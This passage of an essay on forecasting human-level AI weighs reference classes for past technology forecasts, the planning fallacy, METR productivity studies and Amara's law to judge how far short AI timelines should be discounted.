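A forecast's estimated chance of success depends on which other forecasts it is grouped with. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright later had a panel of experts judge the results for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018) reports that the figure was about 80% for computers and communication and below about 50% for every other field. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" therefore had about a 45% chance of success as a member of the whole list and about an 80% chance as a forecast about computing,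 and both figures are correct.

### Refusing to choose

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that there is no adequate reference class for estimating the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash because many similar drivers have used similar roads. Political events are harder to forecast this way, since people disagree about which past events resemble them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction by AI is harder still, because nothing in the past is similar enough and the choice of class comes down to the forecaster's intuition. They concluded that estimates of this risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

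The arrival of human-level AI is a less extreme case, because people have often tried to build new technologies and predicted when they would succeed. The argument still has some force, since no earlier invention could do nearly all intellectual work. But Premise 3 requires today's forecasts to belong to the same class as the old ones, so a sceptic who says today's forecasts belong to no class can't also cite the old failures against them.

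The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to choose a reference class is itself a choice. Someone who estimates a 50% chance within ten years from current systems, and who rejects every reference class, keeps the 50% and so doesn't discount it at all for past failed predictions. A government that ignores all such estimates still has to decide how much to spend on preparing, and spending nothing makes sense only if the probability is low or preparation is useless.

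Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that they would set aside the 50% too, and that some precautions are worth taking at almost any probability. But that doesn't settle whether to take expensive precautions, which are worthwhile only if the probability is high enough.

### What makes a class useful

Some reference classes are better guides than others, even if none is uniquely correct. The past forecasts should rest on evidence similar to today's, and the forecasters should have had similar reasons to be accurate or to exaggerate. The class should contain enough cases, with sufficiently separate causes, to give an informative base rate. Whoever uses the class should also choose it before knowing that base rate. It is easy to break this last rule without noticing, because a sceptic naturally thinks of fusion power, which is long overdue, and an enthusiast thinks of the moon landing, which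 met its deadline.

The tests also conflict. The more closely we require past cases to resemble today's, the fewer of them remain.

Earlier forecasts of human-level AI are the obvious class to start with, because they concern the same event. Some of the incentives are also similar, since the heads of AI companies need investors much as researchers in Patrick Winston's day needed grants. But, as we have seen, the base rate of success in this class has to be 0% until human-level AI exists, and the misses are not independent. Whether the old forecasts rested on evidence similar to today's is a large, separate question, and a sceptic who assumes that they did has assumed most of premise 3.

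### Apocalypses, fusion and driverless cars

Some critics group short timelines with predictions of the end of the world, which have all failed. But anyone who calculated a base rate for human extinction would get zero, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

For lesser catastrophes, the rate depends on which warnings we count. The list is long if we include every date a religious sect has announced, though hardly any evidence supports those dates, and short if we count only scientifically serious warnings. Some warnings of wars and epidemics came true, such as those in the 1930s of another great war. But none of these lists is about when a technology will arrive. A person can expect human-level AI by 2030 and also expect it to go well, so this class is much more relevant to how dangerous AI will be than to when it will arrive.

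Fusion power is a better match, because it is a hard technical goal that able people have pursued for decades. Arthur C. Clarke suggested in 1960 that factories might be using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea before the end of the century, but none were. Muehlhauser discusses an old forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which was correct. There seems to be no scored collection of fusion forecasts, so the joke that fusion is always thirty years away is not a measured base rate.

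Driverless cars are a closer comparison still, because they depend on AI. Between about 2017 and 2022, companies made aggressive promises about them, and some of those companies have since given up, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. A 2016 prediction of driverless taxis by 2020 was therefore right in those suburbs but wrong almost everywhere else. If human-level AI follows this pattern, forecasters could be roughly right about when the first system will work but years too early about its general use.

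Some sceptics define the reference class as all forecasts that AI will do practical work, such as driving or factory assembly, and exclude forecasts about games and exams. This distinction is reasonable, and a sceptic could have drawn it before seeing the results. A class of "slow projects" is harder to defend, because people choose its members for being slow. Its base rate of on-time completion would be low even if most ambitious projects finished on time. A fair version would have to include every technology that researchers seriously set out to build, including those that arrived early. Davidson attempted something close to this with his priors.

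### Long-range technology forecasts

Technology forecasts in general provide far more cases. In 2019 Muehlhauser tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but old forecasting exercises taught him little. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives his reasons. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others are precise but hard to check. Researchers testing a forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over.

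Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence. Few exercises compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the forecasts were difficult. Many had no plan to check the results, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. When one method scored better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why, and it is hard to tell whether their lessons apply to other questions.

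Muehlhauser had commissioned one of these studies, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports, most of them published in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, or three years for a ten-year forecast. By this rule, 35% of all the forecasts and 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. Mullins found that the dates were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the idea that forecasters lean towards early dates. But this result leaves out forecasts of events that still haven't happened, since there is no actual date to compare them with, and those may be the most over-optimistic forecasts.

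The scoring rule also produced some strange results. A 1975 report described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. This counted as a 13-year error because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, used the same 30% rule. It tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. As Kott and Perconti report, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Mullins found no such decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. Either way, the 14% is not a good guide to short timelines, which extend about ten years at most.

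Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in their sample. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and ten senior US Army scientists judged them, giving partial credit where it seemed fair. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies that gather, process or disrupt information averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies such as weapons and vehicles averaged 0.65.

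These scores are higher partly because the test was easier. A technology counted if, by 2020, it was on sale, it was in experimental use, or a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world. Arriving early didn't count against it. The test was harder in one respect, because Kott and Perconti treated forecasts of what was "possible, if research goes well" as forecasts of what "will be available". Short timelines are also predictions that something will exist by a certain year, so this rule suits them better than the 30% rule does. The forecasts themselves are a weaker match, because a robotic scout vehicle is a much smaller step than human-level AI.

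Older forecasts did worse. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to examine the track record of people who had thought about technology like AI but were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions in it, leaving out their stories.

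Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out ambiguous cases, and its last column totals the results for the three writers. "Difficult" predictions are those that went beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein | Together |
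|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |
| About what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 110 of 216 (51%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's predictions look impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Overall, Karnofsky considers the three "mediocre" but not hopeless. He thinks today's AI forecasts should do better because they come from people who have spent thousands of hours on the arguments, whereas the novelists were mostly guessing. He argues that they deserve serious attention even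 if they are only as good as Asimov's.

Karnofsky had already argued publicly that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer. But he picked the writers before seeing their scores, and few of the other reference classes were chosen before their results were known. A larger problem is that most of the predictions had no date. Arb gave each undated prediction the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones, so the scores measure whether these writers foresaw what would happen much better than whether they knew when. Only 18 settled predictions were difficult, about technology and definitely dated. Eleven of those came true, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

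People also disagree about how to score past predictions. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. One reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb had marked this prediction as wrong, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, tried something similar with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached almost the opposite verdict. By his count, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Part of the gap between Luu and Karnofsky must come from the graders, because an article praising Kurzweil gave him 86% on the same predictions that Luu graded at 7%. Karnofsky cites other assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, which found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three false for every true one for 2019. *dan luu on futurist predictions*,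 a reply to Luu's criticism of Karnofsky, also favors evaluating such records quite differently.

A base rate can therefore depend as much on who grades the forecasts as on who made them. *Futurism's Track Record* offers the impression that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become possible, but often too optimistic about dates. If that is right, it would reconcile some of these results, and it would mean that counts that ignore dates overstate futurists' accuracy.

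### Extending a measured trend

Forecasts that extend a measured trend are a more promising match for today's short timelines, many of which also rely on a trend. In Mullins's data, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of those from expert opinion. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the settled expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report and half the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. Without the NASA report, about 37% of the trend forecasts succeeded, no better than forecasts from models.

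Albright's results provide some further support. According to Kott and Perconti, he suggested that the 1967 forecasts about computing did well because computers were already visibly becoming more capable and less expensive, and both trends continued.

Kurzweil also relied on trends, but he misread them. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the true rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. If Kurzweil had plotted the data, he would have seen a roughly straight line, with no sign of acceleration. He made a similar mistake with computer chips, fitting a curve to past progress and expecting it to steepen when engineers widely expected growth to slow and even undergraduate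 courses taught the reasons.

Luu concludes that successful forecasters had deep knowledge of their subject and learned from their mistakes, though he admits he chose his successful examples from memory. His conclusion suggests splitting the reference class into people who understand what drives a trend and people who only extrapolate it. That split seems sensible, but it leaves fewer cases in each group, and deciding where a current forecaster belongs requires examining the forecast itself.

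### The people now forecasting

The narrowest class is the record of people who now expect human-level AI soon. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to use money and careers to do the most good. Talk of AI risk dominated the event. He wrote in an article that he feared a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement capable of helping poor people and animals.

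In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was plainly wrong. He had been sceptical partly because only a small community took the subject seriously, and he thought mainstream computer scientists and insurers would be preparing for AI if it really mattered so much. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it, and he trusts the community "much, much more". He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for AI in 2025 were very accurate and erred mainly by expecting too little revenue. He also notes that in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

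This class matches today's forecasters better than any other, since it consists of the same people. But Matthews chose the community after it had turned out to be right. Karnofsky quotes a warning from the economist Tyler Cowen against judging past thinkers by the ones who became famous for a big success. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, a futurist movement of the 1990s, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. (He also now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk.)

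The community's successful predictions also differ from the ones it makes now. In 2015 its members agreed that AI would probably improve quickly and could transform society, but not on when it would reach human level. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that was still 2070. Their success is good evidence against dismissing them because their ideas sound strange, but weaker evidence that they can predict when something nobody has yet seen will happen.

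### How the discount changes

Suppose again that someone looks only at current systems and gives human-level AI a 50% chance within ten years. The table averages that 50% with the base rate from each reference class. This crude method gives the class as much weight as all the present evidence. Using the base rate alone would move each estimate twice as far from 50%.

| Reference class | Base rate | Change to a 50% forecast, in percentage points | Main weakness |
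|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of human-level AI | 0% | Down 25 | The rate has to be 0% until human-level AI exists |
| Predictions of human extinction | 0% | Down 25 | Concerns a different event, and nobody could record a success |
| Fusion power and driverless cars | Not measured | Unknown | People choose the examples for being slow |
| Technology forecasts (Mullins; Albright) | 37–45% | Down 3–7 | Includes many modest predictions |
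| Difficult predictions by three novelists | 40% | Down 5 | Most had no date and little evidence behind them |
| Forecasts about computing and information (Albright; Kott and Perconti) | 80–87% | Up 15–19 | Mostly much smaller steps than human-level AI |
| Forecasts from quantitative trends (Mullins) | 48% | Down 1 | Half the successes come from one report |
| Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu graded them | 7% | Down 22 | One forecaster and one strict marker |
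| The people now forecasting | Not measured for human-level AI | Unknown | Matthews chose the group after its successes |

Reference classes that contain many settled cases and were chosen without regard to their results support a discount of a few points. The large discounts come from classes whose base rate had to be zero, or from one forecaster's record. A sceptic could argue for a large discount on the grounds that today's forecasters are making Kurzweil's mistake, but would need evidence about their methods.

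The sceptic can also object that human-level AI is far more ambitious than the technologies people typically forecast. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were about human hibernation, and human-level AI may have more in common with hibernation than with satellite television, which was among the best-rated. This is a fair objection to the 37–45% range. One answer is to use Davidson's comparison with other ambitious research goals, but his 4.6% was a starting point for judging present evidence. Someone who reached 50% carefully should already have taken that starting point into account, so averaging it in would count it twice.

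The discount also depends on how confident the forecast was. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser interprets as expecting about that share to come true. They described a separate list of less likely innovations as even bets, "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have been more confident in the main list. Only 45% of their forecasts were correct, so they were far too confident. A forecaster who gave every item a 50% chance would have come close to the actual rate.

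Using these technology forecasts as the reference class lowers a 50% forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, but it would lower a 90% forecast by 23 to 27. They therefore give much more reason to doubt someone who is nearly certain of human-level AI within ten years than someone who gives it even odds.

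## Whether researchers are too optimistic about their own field

Most reference classes with a usable record support only a small discount on an even-odds forecast. A sceptic can still argue for a larger discount by naming a cause of error that would have misled Minsky in 1967 and would mislead an AI researcher today. The usual candidate is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have finished. Psychologists have measured how large it is. If it affects whole fields of research, it would be the shared bias that premise 3 requires.

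### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two ways of estimating how long a project will take. One is to work through the project's tasks and likely difficulties. The other is to ask how long similar projects usually take. Psychologists now call these the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it bases the estimate on a plan.

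The inside view can go wrong even when every step in it is sensible. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. If ten independent problems could delay it, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). People rarely recognize that ten small risks add up to a large one. They may add some slack to the schedule, but usually too little, because they start from the plan and adjust it.

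Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that moves an expert's estimate towards the average for similar cases:

*corrected estimate = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)*

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If *r* were 0, the publisher should ignore the manuscript and predict 4,000.

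### Late theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students were in their final term, so they should already have done most of the work. Each gave a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| Date requested | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
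|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best guesses. That average excludes four who still hadn't finished two terms later. But the students who predicted they would take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

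A later experiment in the same paper gives sceptics less support. Another 123 students each read about someone with a computer assignment and predicted when that person would finish it. The people doing the assignments had expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted about 8.5 days, so their error was slightly larger in the pessimistic direction, and they were no more accurate overall. Armstrong and Sotala cite this paper for the view that managers are often good at estimating projects they are not involved in, which is more than the experiment supports. An outsider who adds years to a researcher's predicted date may likewise overcorrect for the researcher's optimism.

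### Railways, dams and a school curriculum

Large building projects provide a bigger record. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, a systematic way to take the outside view. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. On average, after allowing for inflation, railways had cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. The cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. In 2004 the British government decided to use the method when appraising large transport projects.

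Delays are more relevant to AI than costs. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, cites average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. Most of the comparisons it describes favoured Flyvbjerg's method over conventional ones, but a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, possibly because the forecasts there were already fairly accurate.

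Some critics think complexity and honest error explain overruns better than bias does. Flyvbjerg replies that honest errors should average out to about zero, and these errors don't. His argument isn't decisive for delays, since a two-year project can finish five years late but at most two years early.

Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not thought to use this history in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

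### From one project to a whole field

Some of this carries over to AI. Researchers can't list the problems that will come after their current ones, so they are likely to leave those later problems out of their estimates. They may also explain away earlier failures. In Buehler's experiments, people who finished late tended to blame circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. A forecaster who says Minsky's predictions failed only because computers were too slow is giving the same kind of explanation, though it could be true.

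In other ways, forecasting human-level AI is unlike planning a thesis or a building. A student writing a thesis knows roughly what steps remain and controls most of them. Nobody knows the remaining steps to human-level AI even roughly, and no forecaster controls the companies competing to build it. A building project also needs every step to go right, whereas a field can reach its goal if any one team succeeds. If ten teams each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. AI companies use similar methods, so their chances are not independent, but someone who judged each company separately could still easily underestimate the field's chance of success.

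Kahneman and Tversky saw that their correction would not always work. Their example was predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found. With little or no record of similar outcomes, an expert has only the inside view. Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem, because we can't calculate *r* for an event that hasn't happened and people disagree about which class average to use.

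Good's 1962 estimate also missed by more than the planning fallacy usually produces. It was too short by a factor of at least four, while the thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted and hydroelectric projects took about 1.7 times as long as planned. The curriculum team's estimate was off by about as much as Good's, so an error that large is possible on an ordinary project, but it is far above the averages. If the planning fallacy affected the early AI forecasters, something else probably did too.

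Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that need "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from goals that need insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but it is much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, for which mathematicians seldom predicted the date of a proof. They complain that many forecasts based on computing power treat AI as grind without showing that it needs no new ideas.

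The more a forecast resembles a work schedule, the better the evidence from railways and theses applies to it. This is awkward for people with short timelines, because a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* resembles a schedule more than Good's guesses did. But its writers are not building the systems they describe, so they are more like Buehler's observers than the students who had to do the assignment.

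### Recruits, money and mortality

Researchers' forecasts could also be too early because optimists are more likely to join the field. Suppose five people estimate that AI is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years away, and the true answer is 30. Their average is correct, but if only the two most optimistic become AI researchers, the average forecast within the field will be 15 years, even though both are honest.

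Researchers who specialise in general intelligence give earlier dates, perhaps because the field attracts people who are already enthusiastic about it, or perhaps because they know more. If recruitment is the cause, a change in their forecasts should be more informative than their average forecast, provided that the same people are answering, because their enthusiasm was there before the change.

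Some overoptimistic forecasts may be deliberate attempts to win funding. Flyvbjerg calls it "strategic misrepresentation" when planners knowingly overstate benefits and understate costs to get their project funded. Railways, for instance, carried on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast. He expects misrepresentation to explain more of the error, and honest optimism less, as political and organisational pressure increases.

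Asking researchers in private can roughly separate sincere optimism from exaggeration, because a sincere optimist should give the same date in a survey as to an investor. AI Impacts found that the dates in public statements were about a decade earlier than those in surveys. Exaggeration could explain this gap, but so could optimists being more willing to speak publicly.

Another possible motive for optimism is the wish to escape death. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated the law in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala found that 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, but this could easily be chance. About nine would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after each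 expected death.

A looser version of the claim is only that people expect AI within their own lifetimes. This is hard to test, because a 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits it whatever their reasons. The data give little support to the idea that fear of death determines when people predict AI will arrive.

### Developers who felt faster

Recent evidence of misplaced optimism comes from METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI tools on each task.

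The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After finishing the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%, and both groups were further off than the programmers. Neither group had tasks to finish, so the planning fallacy is not a good explanation for the result. The trial is therefore poor evidence that insiders are more optimistic than outsiders, though it is good evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, even while using it. This matters for short timelines because some of the reasons for expecting AI to speed up research come from researchers' own reports of how much it helps them.

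Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the new recruits about 4% faster. Both results are compatible with no effect. The range for the returning group, for example, runs from 38% faster to 9% slower.

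Both figures are also probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks from the study for that reason. One reported avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the study easier to turn down. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

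*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25%. Its author deliberately chose values that leaned high.

One alternative METR considered was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't measure how much AI helps overall.

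The slowdown METR found in 2025 is still a valid result for that spring's AI tools, but it is a bad guide to the tools of late 2026. Anyone who cites it as evidence that AI slows programmers down now is ignoring METR's own follow-up.

### Insiders who expected too little

According to Todd's review, AI experts have mostly underestimated recent progress on AI benchmarks, though by less than superforecasters and the public did.

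Some people who follow AI research closely have also been surprised by how much it is speeding up. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines because of an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the assessment, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

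Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration of AI R&D several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought too fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI was much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. An insider who had been systematically too optimistic about AI research should not have been surprised by such rapid progress.

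The estimate is less solid than these reactions might suggest. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Like Todd's evidence, METR's concerns how fast AI is progressing and doesn't show how much more progress is needed.

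### Which forecasts to correct

If the planning fallacy applied in full to someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance within ten years, their median wait would be ten years plus the typical delay. The last column below is based on the assumption that the chance of success is the same every year.

| Source of the correction | Typical delay | Corrected median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
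| Transport projects | 23% | 12.3 years | 43% |
| Dams | 45% | 14.5 years | 38% |
| Students' theses | 64% | 16.4 years | 35% |
| Hydroelectric projects | 74% | 17.4 years | 33% |

These discounts, of 7 to 17 percentage points, are larger than most discounts based on technology forecasts in general. They are probably too large for a forecast about the whole field, because the forecaster isn't carrying out a plan and any of several teams could reach the goal first. The discount should be smaller still if the forecaster has already allowed for unknown obstacles. Recent errors in forecasts of test scores give no reason to add time to those forecasts.

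A proportional correction also adds little time to the shortest timelines. If someone predicted in November 2026 that AI would overtake human researchers by the end of 2027, even the hydroelectric figure would move the date only to autumn 2028. A sceptic who thinks such a forecast is wrong by decades needs a different argument, such as that the field is missing an insight that no amount of work will replace.

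The correction fits best when a company forecasts its own products. A chief executive who says in December 2026 that the company will build AGI by the end of 2030 is describing a project with a plan and a budget, and has investors to impress. Adding the usual delay of 23% to 74% to those four years would move the date to between late 2031 and late 2033.

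## Hype cycles, Amara's law and optimism in boom years

A boom could make a whole field too optimistic at once, including people who have no project of their own to finish. As money and attention increase, a date that would have sounded absurd five years earlier can start to sound moderate. If both today's short timelines and Simon's and Minsky's came about this way, they would share the bias that premise 3 requires. People who make this charge often cite Amara's law or the hype cycle, two generalisations about how expectations of a technology rise and fall.

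### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, observed that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978. It also quotes a similar "modern maxim" from a 1965 book by J. C. R. Licklider, about expecting too much of one year and too little of five or ten. It is unclear where Amara first wrote his version down. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, quotes Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984 and expects that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. According to Saffo, Amara considered it an obvious rule of thumb and was uncomfortable with calling it his law.

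A sceptic can cite the short-run half of Amara's law against someone who expects human-level AI by 2030, and an enthusiast can cite the long-run half against someone who expects it in 2100. To decide which half applies, we need to know how long the short run lasts and when it began. Ridley thinks we expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. By that rule, people should now be underestimating AI if we count from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, judging it about right if we count from the neural network boom of 2012, and overestimating it if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

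Ridley's example of the internet fits his rule poorly. William Gibson imagined a world of linked computers in a 1984 novel, and Ridley thinks the idea looked a bit overrated fifteen years later, when by his rule it should have looked about right. But he also gives a good example of a sceptic's mistake, the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

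The law is also about a technology's effects, not the date of its invention. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein argues that people overestimate short-run effects because engineers overlook obstacles such as purchasing rules, training and the habits of existing staff. He argues that people underestimate long-run effects because it is hard to foresee how the changes made by thousands of separate firms will combine. The MP3 format, for example, which made music files small enough to send over the internet, had worked for years before agreements on licences and payment allowed a lawful market for them.

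Amara's law is therefore a good reason to expect labour to be fully automated some time after the technology for it exists. It gives much less reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, because the first user would be the company that built it. Greenstein contrasts the lab, where problems are well defined and everyone wants the same thing, with the messier organisations outside.

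To test Amara's law, someone would have to fix the length of the short and long run in advance, choose a measure of effect, and record what people expected of many technologies, including ones that later flopped. Ridley and Greenstein instead offer examples, mostly of technologies that succeeded. Open Philanthropy judged Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations for the year 2000 too optimistic, which makes it a partial counterexample to the claim that people underestimate long-run effects. But such a list can't show how far Kahn and Wiener underestimated effects they never imagined.

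### Gartner's curve

The hype cycle is a more detailed version of the same idea. Gartner, a research firm, introduced it in 1995 as a curve of expectations over time. After a breakthrough, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as products disappoint. They recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner says the full cycle commonly takes three to five years, but adds that some technologies "fall off along the way". That caveat makes the curve hard to refute, because a technology that never recovers can count as having fallen off rather than as a counterexample.

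In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the curve in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. They suggested studying peaks and disappointments within existing models of how technologies mature, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace, and "emergent computing", which disappeared. It also showed speech recognition as almost ready, but the technology took decades more. Mullany found that few technologies had followed the curve and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones in their early years.

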